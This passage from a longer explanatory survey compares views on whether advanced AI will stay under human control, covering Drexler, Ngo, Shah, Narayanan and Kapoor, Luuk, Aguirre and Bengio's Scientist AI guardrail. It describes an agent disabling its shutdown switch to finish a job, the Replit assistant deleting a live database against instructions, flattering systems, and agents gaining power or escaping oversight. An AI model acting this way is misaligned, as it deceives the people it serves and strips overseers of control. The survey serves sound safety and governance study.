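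His forecast is therefore mainly about the order of events. In the formula from the first section, it lowers the probability that people will be unable to control general agents more than the probability that such agents will arrive. By the time they appear, people could already have superintelligent help with security, testing and the design of safe agents. This requires powerful services to arrive well before powerful agents. If someone can turn the services into an agent within weeks, people will have little time to prepare.

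The past seven years have supported some of the argument. AI has sped up AI research without a single agent rewriting itself in private, and developers still train a model, freeze it and release it as a version. But Drexler expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and a single large language model can provide hundreds of them, including translation, coding and answering medical questions. Four years after the report, he acknowledged that this significantly weakened his argument that a unified agent would be harder to build than a set of services, though he didn't think it settled the matter. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

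Drexler still expects specialisation to matter. In a June 2025 essay, "Orchestrating Intelligence", he suggested that even being a generalist would become a specialised role, with broadly capable models coordinating others. This is a plausible way to organise AI, but it gives up much of the original separation between services. A coordinator that understands every service and decides when to use each one has most of the abilities of a general agent, and its safety depends on how much it is allowed to do without asking.

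### Why AI need not inherit an animal's drives

Drexler later addressed where an AI's goals would come from in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, published on 21 November 2025, which he substantially revised and renamed *The Resource Frame* in January 2026. He argues that people expect intelligent machines to protect themselves because every intelligent creature they have met evolved. Over billions of years, any lineage that failed to survive long enough to reproduce died out, so self-preservation became a foundation for everything else animals do.

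AI developers select for different things than evolution does. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, and researchers keep the designs and datasets that give better results. Nothing in this process rewards a particular model for staying in existence. Researchers can use what they learn from a failed version in the next one, and laboratories can adopt each other's good ideas, whereas bats could not acquire wings from birds. Drexler compares AI to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasant, often weakening traits that would help them survive in the wild.

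The original title claimed more than Drexler argues. He accepts that AI systems can pursue goals, and describes several ways they might come to protect themselves. Language models learn from text by and about people who want to live and gain power, and can imitate them. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for successful actions, can also produce goal-directed behaviour, as can a design that maintains goals over time. But he thinks these tendencies depend on choices that developers can change, whereas an animal's drive to survive is built into everything about it.

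The comparison with animals is a good reply to the claim that intelligence automatically brings a will to live, but MIRI's argument doesn't depend on that claim. The office agent in the previous section disabled its switch to finish a software project, and would have had no use for survival afterwards. Drexler replies that instrumental convergence applies only to systems that act on final goals, not to those that only reason about them. That is correct, but companies increasingly train systems to act until they finish a job, so instrumental convergence may apply to more of their products.

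People also disagree about what developers are doing when they train a model. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares their role to natural selection's, since they reward good behaviour without knowing what mechanism produces it. Drexler would compare it to a breeder's. A breeder doesn't understand the animal's brain either, but can decide which animals to keep, and dogs have turned out fairly well. But breeders are cleverer than their dogs. They can usually tell when a dog is dangerous, and the dog doesn't know that it has to pass a test. The comparison is therefore more reassuring about current models than about a superintelligence.

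AI systems might also start to undergo natural selection. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that this would give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, examines this claim. Such drives would evolve only if systems that protect themselves spread faster than systems that don't. At present, companies decide which models to keep running, and they retire old ones when better ones are ready. Conditions would be closer to those in the wild if agents could copy themselves onto computers that nobody monitors.

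Drexler is more worried that developers will get what they select for. A system trained to please people may flatter or mislead them, just as social media algorithms trained to hold attention have made some people addicted. People could gradually lose their judgment without any AI resisting them. This harm would be serious, but it is closer to the passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues set aside than to an uncontrollable general intelligence.

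In the revised essay, Drexler argues that the burden of proof falls on those who expect disaster. In his view, they have to show that every sufficiently capable AI would become a dangerous agent, while he only has to show that some safe architectures exist. This misstates the dispute. Yudkowsky's map already implies that some safe design probably exists, and MIRI itself thinks people could align a superintelligence given enough time. One safe design among 100 is compatible with every row of the table, so to support a forecast, Drexler also has to show that developers will build the safe architectures and avoid building the others.

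### Can separate services compete?

Whether developers will build the safe architectures depends partly on how well those architectures work. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo assessed Drexler's ideas in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He found it plausible that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a superhuman general system. But he thought it would be hard to make a very powerful service safe on its own, or to combine weak services into something that could compete with a unified agent.

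He used his own essay as an example of work that is hard to divide. To write it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise that impression, and draw on broad background knowledge. It isn't clear how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that did the writing. The two could exchange information in a form they had learned for themselves, but people would then find it harder to see what each part was doing, so the arrangement would lose much of its safety advantage.

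Dividing work can also introduce errors. Suppose a project requires 20 handovers between services, and each handover succeeds 98% of the time. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.98^20, or about 67%. If a checking service catches and corrects half of the errors, this rises to about 82%. A company would still have a reason to choose a unified agent that succeeded 90% of the time, unless it valued being able to inspect the intermediate steps more than the higher success rate.

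Drexler replies that a unified agent has to solve the same coordination problems internally, where nobody can see them. Large human organisations also rely on specialists, and an expert in organic chemistry rarely needs to consult one in ancient Greek. Specialisation works well for jobs that divide naturally. But people use many of the same mental abilities for chemistry and Greek, and Ngo expected it to be efficient to put shared abilities into one system that could pick up new tasks quickly. Large language models have largely supported his expectation, since developers train one model at great expense and then adapt it to many uses.

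The other half of the dilemma concerns coordination. A service that assigns work to all the others would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow a plan for months. If it had the wrong goal, it could use safe services to pursue that goal. Drexler could divide the coordinator into smaller services too, but it would again be unclear whether the divided version could compete.

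Ngo also expected people to lose their roles in the system. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, shareholders may see no need for the executive. They could instead connect the two AIs and tell them to maximise the company's value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Drexler's claim that people have little incentive to give up strategic decisions is one of the weaker parts of his case, because it assumes that human review will continue to add enough value to justify the delay.

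### Have long-running agents overtaken the argument?

Unlike Drexler, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expected integrated systems to outperform collections of services once developers had enough data and computing power. But in 2019 he suggested that powerful services might still come well before powerful agents, because the methods of the time produced systems that optimised over a limited period, such as one game or one translation. It was unclear how to use those methods to build a system that planned over the very long term, and connecting several systems with short horizons seemed much easier.

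For example, one service could spend an hour producing a plan, and another could carry out the next step. Together they could work on a project for years, though neither would pursue a goal beyond its own short task. A critic objected that a plan to cure cancer might still include deceiving anyone who would interfere. Shah conceded that a plan could contain dangerous intermediate goals even if the planner had none of its own, but he thought this would be easier to deal with. People can read a plan before anyone acts on it, unless they connect the planner directly to the service that carries out its plans.

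Part of Shah's argument is now out of date. The leading agents METR has tested can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, and developers built them by extending existing methods. It is no longer reasonable to expect a long delay before AI can plan and act over many steps, at least where success is easy to check.

But a long task doesn't imply an unlimited goal. The working week is how long a person would need, and the agent may need much less time. An agent can work through thousands of steps toward a result that its user specified and then stop. METR's measurements don't show that these systems have goals for what happens after they finish, or that they carry a goal from one assignment to the next. Shah's distinction between bounded tasks and open-ended aims therefore still holds, though his doubts about how soon developers could extend the horizon look dated.

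A time limit generally gives less protection the longer the job it allows. The office agent's job lasted only a week, yet the agent could gain by disabling its switch when nobody was watching. Tampering reduced its chance of success from 95% to 94%, so it was worthwhile if the chance of a shutdown was above about 1.05%. If staff have a 2% chance of shutting the agent down on each working day, a job passes that threshold after a little over half a day. The threshold would be different with other numbers, but longer jobs generally leave more time for something to interfere. A time limit is therefore good protection for a translation that takes seconds, but much weaker protection for a week of unsupervised programming, which also needs safeguards such as restricted permissions and monitoring.

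Shah later suggested that, at any given time, the most complex projects require a structured arrangement of several systems. As data and computing power increase, a single system takes over those projects, and people build new structures for harder ones. This pattern fits the evidence better than permanent dominance by either services or agents. Shah expected it to continue until AI reaches about human level and was unsure what would follow. If he is right, the structures that make AI easier to inspect will keep shifting to the hardest projects, while integrated systems do more of the ordinary work.

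### When researchers converge on the same design

Research practice can limit which designs get built without favouring the safe ones. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) gives examples from the history of technology. Petrol cars beat steam and electric cars that would have done less damage to the environment. Early military demand helped establish a type of nuclear reactor less suitable for civilian use. Once a design has a lead, engineers learn to work with it, suppliers make parts for it, and switching becomes expensive even after its faults are obvious.

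Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, also benefited from luck. Researchers had developed many of its main ideas by the 1980s but couldn't use them on a large scale until the 2010s, when they had much more data and more powerful chips. Companies had developed these graphics chips for video games, and the chips happened to suit neural networks. Deep learning's success then attracted money for more data and better hardware, which made the method even more attractive.

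To find out whether this was crowding out other ideas, Klinger and colleagues downloaded 1.84 million papers posted to a preprint archive up to August 2020. They identified the AI papers, used software to sort their contents into topics, and measured diversity by how evenly the papers were spread across topics, how different the topics were from each other, and a combination of the two. Evenness and the combined measure rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The difference between topics grew earlier and more smoothly. "Narrowing" here refers to the range of research, not to narrow systems. If anything, the line of research that prospered led to today's general models.

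Companies studied a less diverse range of topics than other institutions on all three measures. They concentrated on deep learning and the hardware for it, and did relatively little work on health applications or the ethical and legal implications of AI. Their papers received about 26 citations on average, compared with about 14 for papers without a company author. Company papers still received roughly twice as many citations after the researchers adjusted for topic, year and number of institutions. Companies worked most closely with elite American universities, whose own research was comparatively narrow.

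The study supports the general idea that research practice directs AI development into a small part of the design space, but not the idea that this part is safe. Researchers had strong reasons to choose methods that performed well on the available hardware and led quickly to products. Those reasons could easily outweigh the fact that nobody can read a network's goals from its internal numbers. Similarly, in economic models that Klinger and colleagues cite, individual researchers gain by working on the leading technology, even when everyone would benefit if some of them kept working on an alternative.

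A count of topics doesn't measure risk, and a field may reasonably abandon ideas that don't work. The study is descriptive, so it can't show that companies caused the stagnation. Its data also end more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. The study found some signs that individual organisations' research was becoming more diverse, even as diversity across the whole field levelled off.

Convergence could help with safety, because a method that makes one company's model easier to control is more likely to work on a competitor's if the two are built alike. In the example of the ten developers, a shared method reduced the chance of at least one dangerous system from 65% to 10%. But if the shared method failed, all ten systems would be dangerous, and nobody would have a different kind of AI to use instead.

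## The view that AI will stay under human control like earlier technologies

Drexler's forecast depends on which systems developers build. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think people can stay in control even if developers build highly capable general systems, because laws, companies and professions limit what any technology can do. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a powerful tool, like electricity or the internet, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

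Proponents of this view argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, which gives people time to adapt, and that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the arguments for these two claims hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one and doubt the other. Slow adoption wouldn't prevent a loss of control if a dangerous system could escape from the first company to run it.

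### Why adoption takes longer than invention

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a laboratory result to social change into stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can proceed. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others |
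| Products | An AI code editor | Products have to work in real conditions, where errors can be costly |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People need time to learn how to use a new tool well |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations and laws have to change, often together |

Self-driving cars show how long the second stage can take. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar way, since better driving lets developers collect better data, which they use to improve the driving further. But this process took more than two decades, because a car that makes mistakes can kill people.

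Another example is a tool that the software company Epic built to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

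A more capable model wouldn't remove most of these delays, because their causes lie outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore told readers who were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 not to count it as evidence for their view, and added that a breakthrough the next day wouldn't be evidence against it either. This is consistent, but it makes benchmark scores a weak test of the view. The relevant evidence is how people use AI and what they let it do.

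### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". The usual picture places animals, people and future machines on a single scale of intelligence. They object that intelligence isn't one measurable quantity, and that people's abilities include what they can do with tools. They therefore think an AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. In their view, what matters for society is power, the ability to change one's environment.

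They also doubt that AI can far surpass people at many important tasks. They predict that it won't be much better than trained teams with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think good forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy, because elections depend partly on chance.

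The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes AI automating AI research and rapidly becoming superintelligent. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group jokes that the same reasoning would prove that no machine can be larger than a person, even though a jumbo jet is, because "large" could refer to height, weight or volume. The group accepts that some errors are unavoidable but sees no reason why the best people have done so far should be the limit.

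The point about the jet is sound. An AI that outperformed people at nearly all cognitive tasks would fit Aguirre's definition of superintelligence, whether or not intelligence forms a single scale. Comparing AI with people who use AI is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a beginner with a chess engine can match the engine only by making the moves it recommends.

The distinction between capability and power is more useful. Suppose a company has an AI agent that pays its suppliers. The agent's capability includes reading invoices, spotting fraud and preparing payments, while its power depends on its access to the company's bank account. The company could let it pay anyone any amount, or restrict it to known suppliers and payments below $1,000. If the company upgrades to a better model, the agent becomes more capable, but the limit stays at $1,000 until somebody changes it.

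Security engineers call this approach least privilege, which means that each program gets only the access it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor would combine it with audits, which check how well a system does its job, and monitoring, which alerts people when it behaves unexpectedly. They don't want a person to approve every action, because people who have to approve thousands of payments tend to stop reading them, and a company that requires approval for every action may lose business to one that doesn't.

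They expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work. In the example, the accounts department would spend less time paying invoices and more time setting limits, investigating alerts and deciding what the agent should do. People would keep their jobs partly because somebody has to control the AI.

However, a capable agent can sometimes acquire more power, for example by persuading a manager to raise the payment limit or by finding a flaw in the bank's software. MIRI's argument implies that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would try to do such things. This view therefore depends mainly on whether limits on power would hold against an agent that tried to remove them.

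### What they predict about general systems

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work, so they don't predict that it will remain narrow. They expect institutions to limit what general systems can do. In the formula from the first section, their argument mostly lowers the last term, the chance that people can't control general agents. It also lowers the middle term, since they don't want AI to have autonomous control of critical systems.

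In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team in the magazine Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It describes "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best people. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can create such a system in a laboratory, for example by building larger language models. They think it would have to learn from the real world, which would take time. They accept that their view will have failed or will no longer be useful if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade.

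They describe their forecast as the median outcome and haven't tried to put probabilities on it, partly because they think [such numbers have no sound basis](). A median doesn't show how likely the extremes are. Two people could both make this forecast even if one puts the chance of losing control at 1% and the other at 30%. The forecast conflicts with MIRI's 90%, but not with the view that the risk is high enough to justify expensive precautions.

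Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their forecast to a world with much more advanced AI than today's, and they don't claim to know what comes after it. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial economy but couldn't have predicted computers.

### How much can authorisation slow an agent down?

Luuk (2026), a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, used a simulation to examine limits of this kind in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. The simulated agents try to gain new capabilities by testing ideas. Most ideas lead nowhere, and some become available only after others have succeeded. An agent's intelligence is the chance that it picks the best available idea instead of choosing at random. This chance is 10% for a regular agent and 90% for a superintelligent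 one. Both take the same time to test an idea.

If s is the chance that an agent picks the best idea and r is the share of ideas that are useful, then:

P(useful pick) = s + (1 − s) × r

When half of the ideas are useful, the superintelligent agent picks a useful one 95% of the time and the regular agent 55% of the time, so intelligence makes little difference. When only 1% are useful, the figures are 90.1% and 10.9%, and the superintelligent agent progresses about eight times as fast. It can never be more than nine times as fast, because 90% is nine times 10%.

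Luuk ran six scenarios 100 times at each level of intelligence. In the digital scenario, where tests are quick, the superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as the regular agent. When some steps required authorisation, it finished 2.8 times as fast. The same requirement reduced its speed advantage over an agent that chose almost entirely at random from 77 times to 18 times.

Requiring every agent to wait for authorisation reduces a faster agent's relative advantage. Suppose one agent needs 86 hours for a project and another needs 10. If both also have to wait 32 hours for authorisation, they take 118 and 42 hours, so the faster agent's advantage falls from 8.6 times to about 2.8. The delay takes up a larger share of the faster agent's time because that agent wastes so little on bad ideas. It still finishes first, but people have an extra 32 hours to notice a problem.

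The result supports the claim that compulsory delays can reduce the advantage of thinking faster. It can't show that an agent would respect them, because the simulated agents can't bypass the authorisation steps. The office agent in an earlier section disabled its switch because the switch obstructed it, and an authorisation step could do the same. The ninefold ceiling also follows from the two levels of intelligence Luuk chose to compare. Luuk says the simulation is not an empirical model of deployed AI systems and leaves out competition between developers and discoveries made by reasoning alone.

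Luuk accepts that restricting a superintelligence's access is ultimately futile if every complex system has a flaw it could use to gain critical powers. But he argues that an agent would have to find the flaw, get the access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. How hard that is depends on the system. A rule that two people must turn physical keys is difficult to get around from a computer, but an agent that obtains a company's passwords could reconfigure the company's cloud servers in seconds. Luuk therefore recommends adding physical steps to the most dangerous processes, though he notes that companies have a commercial incentive to remove approvals that slow them down.

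### Adoption and reliability since 2025

People often cite ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in about two months as proof that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2025 that these users were curious early adopters, and that the number had apparently only doubled a year later. They acknowledged that hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots by then.

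Their better argument is that having access to a technology is different from relying on it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Survey estimates of how many doctors use AI depend on which uses are counted. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures support the claim that serious use lagged behind access in 2024 and 2025, but they are too old to establish how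 much people rely on the much more capable agents of late 2026.

One reason for caution is that a system can be capable without being reliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Narayanan was also a co-author. They borrowed four questions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task?
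- Does it still work when a tool fails or a user rephrases the request?
- Does it know when it is likely to be wrong?
- How much harm do its failures cause?

They turned these questions into 12 measures. For example, they had an agent attempt each task several times and calculated (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate on that task. Suppose two agents succeed half the time overall. One always solves the same half of the tasks, so p is 1 or 0 and it scores 1 on every task. The other has a 50% chance on each task, so it scores 0. An employer could give the first agent only the work it can do, but would have to check everything the second one did.

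Rabanser and colleagues found that capability improved greatly across two years of model releases, while reliability improved only slightly. This fits the prediction that products will take longer to develop than methods, though the study appeared in February 2026, so it can't show how reliable the latest models are. It also didn't test whether agents resist control, and it excluded deliberate attacks and the question of whether a system shares people's values.

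Companies sometimes use unreliable agents for important work. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. The case supports the distinction between capability and power, because the assistant could ignore an instruction but couldn't have deleted the database without permission to change it. It also shows that companies don't always limit an agent's permissions before they deploy it.

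The joint statement predicted that, before strong AGI, AI would mostly function as a tool and wouldn't be able to operate autonomously for long periods. This prediction has fared less well, because a year later agents could finish METR's week-long software tasks, and "tool" no longer describes them well.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, now say they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and they see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

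### AI companies as their own first users

The main objection to this view is that the most important users of AI may face few of these delays. The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on cautious institutions such as hospitals, when the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. AI companies are skilled at using AI, face little regulation, and can use new models before the public can. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

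In the AI Futures Project's scenario, companies use AI to speed up their own research until they have a superintelligence. They can then use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. Slow adoption by everyone else would do little to prevent this.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI can't remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems, such as a lack of real-world data, just by improving its own design. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by AI improving itself. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor had acknowledged that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved this.

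The reply is more convincing about the economy than about control. A company with a brilliant AI would still have to test a new drug on patients, which would take time. But an agent that escaped from the company's computers wouldn't need customers or a regulator's approval. The power of an agent still inside the company would depend mainly on permissions set by its developers, who gain from letting it do more.

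Narayanan and Kapoor think that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project agrees that control can work for systems near human level, but expects it to fail against much more capable ones. It compares the problem to computer security, where a good password stops most criminals but not a determined national intelligence agency.

In their joint statement, the two groups still agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and shouldn't give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also agree that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for it. Narayanan and Kapoor's view relies on outside institutions to limit what AI can do, and those institutions can't limit systems they don't know about.

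## The view that people can choose the safer path

Anthony Aguirre and Yoshua Bengio share much of MIRI's fear about where AI development is heading, but they think a different kind of AI could provide most of the benefits. In their view, laws and design decisions will determine whether people end up with an uncontrollable general intelligence or a set of powerful tools. Aguirre concentrates on what governments should forbid, and Bengio on what researchers should build instead.

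### What Aguirre would allow

In his 2025 essay, Aguirre proposes to "close the gates" to full AGI and superintelligence while people keep developing most other AI. He judges a system by how many of the three properties from the first section (autonomy, generality and intelligence) it has to a high degree. The first four examples in the table are his, and the rest apply his test to other cases.

| System | Strong in | Treatment |
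|---|---|---|
| Bot that bids in auctions | Autonomy | Allowed |
| Small language model | Generality | Allowed |
| AlphaGo | Intelligence | Allowed |
| "Oracle" that answers hard questions on any subject but takes no actions | Generality and intelligence | Allowed with major safeguards |
| Car that drives better than any person | Autonomy and intelligence | Allowed with major safeguards |
| Assistant that runs online errands about as well as an average person | Autonomy and generality | Allowed with major safeguards |
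| Agent that can do the work of a top scientist, lawyer or engineer unsupervised | All three | Barred |

Aguirre draws the line there because the combination makes people so effective, so a system that had it could replace them entirely. Each missing property also gives people a way to stay in charge. The car can't plan around its owners because it understands only roads, the oracle leaves every action to someone else, and people can outwit the assistant. The permitted systems can still do harm. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay, compares them to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in careless hands, and compares full AGI to a pet tiger.

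Developers could also combine permitted systems into a larger one that might be highly general and capable. No component would come close to AGI, and people could monitor how the components worked together. This resembles Drexler's AI services, and it faces Ngo's objection that whatever coordinates the components may need most of the abilities of a general agent. The first *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an international agenda for AI safety research, also called for work on such modular designs, but noted that researchers had done few experiments on how controllable they are.

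Aguirre wants a guarantee that limits what a permitted system can do when it acts by itself. Developers would state the probability of failure and justify that figure, as engineers do in other fields where safety is critical. The maker of a purchasing agent might have to show that it would exceed its budget less than once in a million orders. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. The undecidability theorems don't rule out such proofs for programs designed to be checked.

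Such proofs currently work for short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre hopes AI will extend them to much more complex ones. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus describes methods for quantifying safety as not yet practical for the leading AI systems. A regulator who insisted on them today would therefore have to bar many existing agents or accept weaker evidence.

Aguirre thought people could probably manage AI tools as long as the tools stayed about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. Agents have since become able to finish a week's programming, so a government that adopted his plan now would have to set the limit much closer to products that companies already sell.

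### Computing limits, liability and licensing

Aguirre's plan starts with computing power. Companies would measure and report how much they use, and governments would set hard caps on how much can go to training a model and to running it. The training cap limits how capable a model becomes, and the running cap limits how fast it thinks and how many copies can work at once. Suppose a system needs one unit of computing power to think at human speed, and the running cap is 50 units. Its owner could run 50 copies at human speed, or perhaps one copy 50 times as fast, but couldn't run anything close to MIRI's nation of scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people.

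Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Manufacturers could build in security features, like those in phones, that stop unauthorised work. The *Singapore Consensus* calls such hardware promising, including for checking compliance with international agreements, but describes the engineering as the main barrier.

Even chips that measured computing power perfectly would not measure autonomy or generality. A company can turn a model into an agent by giving it tools, without using any more computing power for training. Inspectors would therefore need to examine what a system can do and what its owner lets it do, as well as how much hardware it uses.

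For systems that combine all three properties, Aguirre would add strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm the system causes, even if the developer took reasonable care. Companies that built more limited and controllable systems would get a "safe harbour" from this rule. Suppose a company could earn $100 million more a year from a fully autonomous agent than from a tool, but the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. Under strict liability, the company would expect to pay an average of $200 million a year for that damage, so it would expect to earn more from the tool.

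However, a company worth $5 billion can't pay $20 billion. Its expected cost would be only $50 million a year, so the agent would again be more profitable. Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap, but nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Liability therefore works best for harms that a company can pay for.

To prevent the worst harms, Aguirre would require developers of the most capable systems to obtain what amounts to a licence. They would have to give extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before building a system and again before releasing it. Less powerful or more specialised systems would face lighter rules. Governments could start with national laws and work toward international agreements like those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

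Aguirre admits that some benefits, including cures for diseases, would arrive later, but he thinks the delay is worth accepting. He also sees a conflict between safety and the distribution of power. He wants strong restrictions on which models developers publish for anyone to download, because users can remove the safeguards, but those restrictions would leave fewer people in control of powerful AI. To counter this, he proposes more public and non-profit development, along with AI assistants that have a legal duty to put their users' interests first.

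### A scientist without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which is much like Aguirre's oracle. It would explain what it observes and estimate how likely things are, without trying to change anything. According to the paper, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals, and affordances, meaning ways to act on the world. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it would have no goals, and its only actions would be to give probabilities.

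They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that estimates whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog has no goal, as long as training rewards only accurate probabilities. It acquires a preference if its developers arbitrarily give cats twice as much weight as dogs.

The first part of Scientist AI is a world model, which generates theories about what causes what. It gives each theory a weight:

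weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(observations, given the theory)

The first factor favours simple theories, since every additional bit halves a theory's weight. The second favours theories that fit the evidence. The other part is an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer) = the sum, over all theories, of P(theory, given the observations) × P(answer, given the theory)

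Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder from a hospital's server, and someone asks how likely this is to destroy patient records. One theory is that the folder contains spare copies, and another is that it contains the only copies. The spare-copies theory is two bits shorter, which makes it four times as likely before considering the evidence. The file names and dates are three times as likely under that theory, so it ends up 12 times as likely as the other, or about 92% against 8%. If deletion has a 0.1% chance of destroying records under the spare-copies theory and an 80% chance under the other, the overall chance is about 6.2%.

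A system that relied only on the best explanation would have answered 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues think ordinary training encourages this kind of overconfidence, because a network can score as well with one explanation that fits the data as with several.

Nobody could list every possible theory, so neural networks would approximate both the world model and the inference machine. The world model could generate practice problems for the inference machine, much as AlphaGo's successors learned by playing against themselves. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network and a lot of practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that science is similar, because a few equations can describe how molecules behave, but predicting what a particular molecule will do takes enormous amounts of calculation. If so, Scientist AI would need only enough real-world data to find good theories,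 and could learn to apply them from simulated examples.

Scientist AI is also meant to separate what is true from what people say. A language model learns to continue what people write, including their lies and mistakes. Scientist AI would instead record that someone wrote "this drug is safe", then consider possible causes, such as that the drug is safe or that its manufacturer paid the writer.

Bengio and colleagues propose several ways to keep an AI system from developing goals. Each question would go to a new copy of the system with no memory of earlier questions. Training would use a fixed set of data, so the system couldn't improve its score by changing the world. Every consistent question would have one correct probability, leaving the system no freedom to choose an answer for its effects.

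Self-fulfilling predictions are an exception. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A forecast that the bank will survive could prove just as accurate. Users could instead ask how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody ever saw the forecast. This removes the system's opportunity to manipulate people, but the answer may be wrong once somebody publishes it.

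A theory could in principle carry a hidden agenda too. Bengio and colleagues think the preference for simplicity would reduce this risk, since an agenda that took ten extra bits to describe would make a theory 1,024 times less likely. They say the risk needs more research.

### Checking what agents do

Bengio and colleagues expect some companies to build powerful agents anyway, so they also designed Scientist AI to act as a guardrail, which checks an agent's proposed actions in three steps:

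1. It lists the plausible interpretations of a safety rule. "Protect patient records", for example, might or might not cover old backups.
2. It estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them.
3. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, it blocks the action.

With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail would stop the agent from deleting the hospital's folder. But if an agent took 200 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. An agent that acts often therefore needs a much lower threshold, which would also block more of its useful work.

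The guardrail also has to be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent might find a harmful plan that the guardrail doesn't recognise. Research on Scientist AI therefore has to keep up with companies that spend far more on agents. As a stopgap, Bengio and colleagues would adapt existing language models to do the checking. In the longer term, they want to train the system from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may also have picked up human goals.

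### What LawZero has published

In 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop these ideas. Its researchers have since argued, in a non-technical overview, that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one outcome over another. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing core parts of Scientist AI at scale. Work at that scale matters because, as of 2025, researchers had tried the proposed methods only on theories about particular domains, with networks much smaller than those of the leading models.

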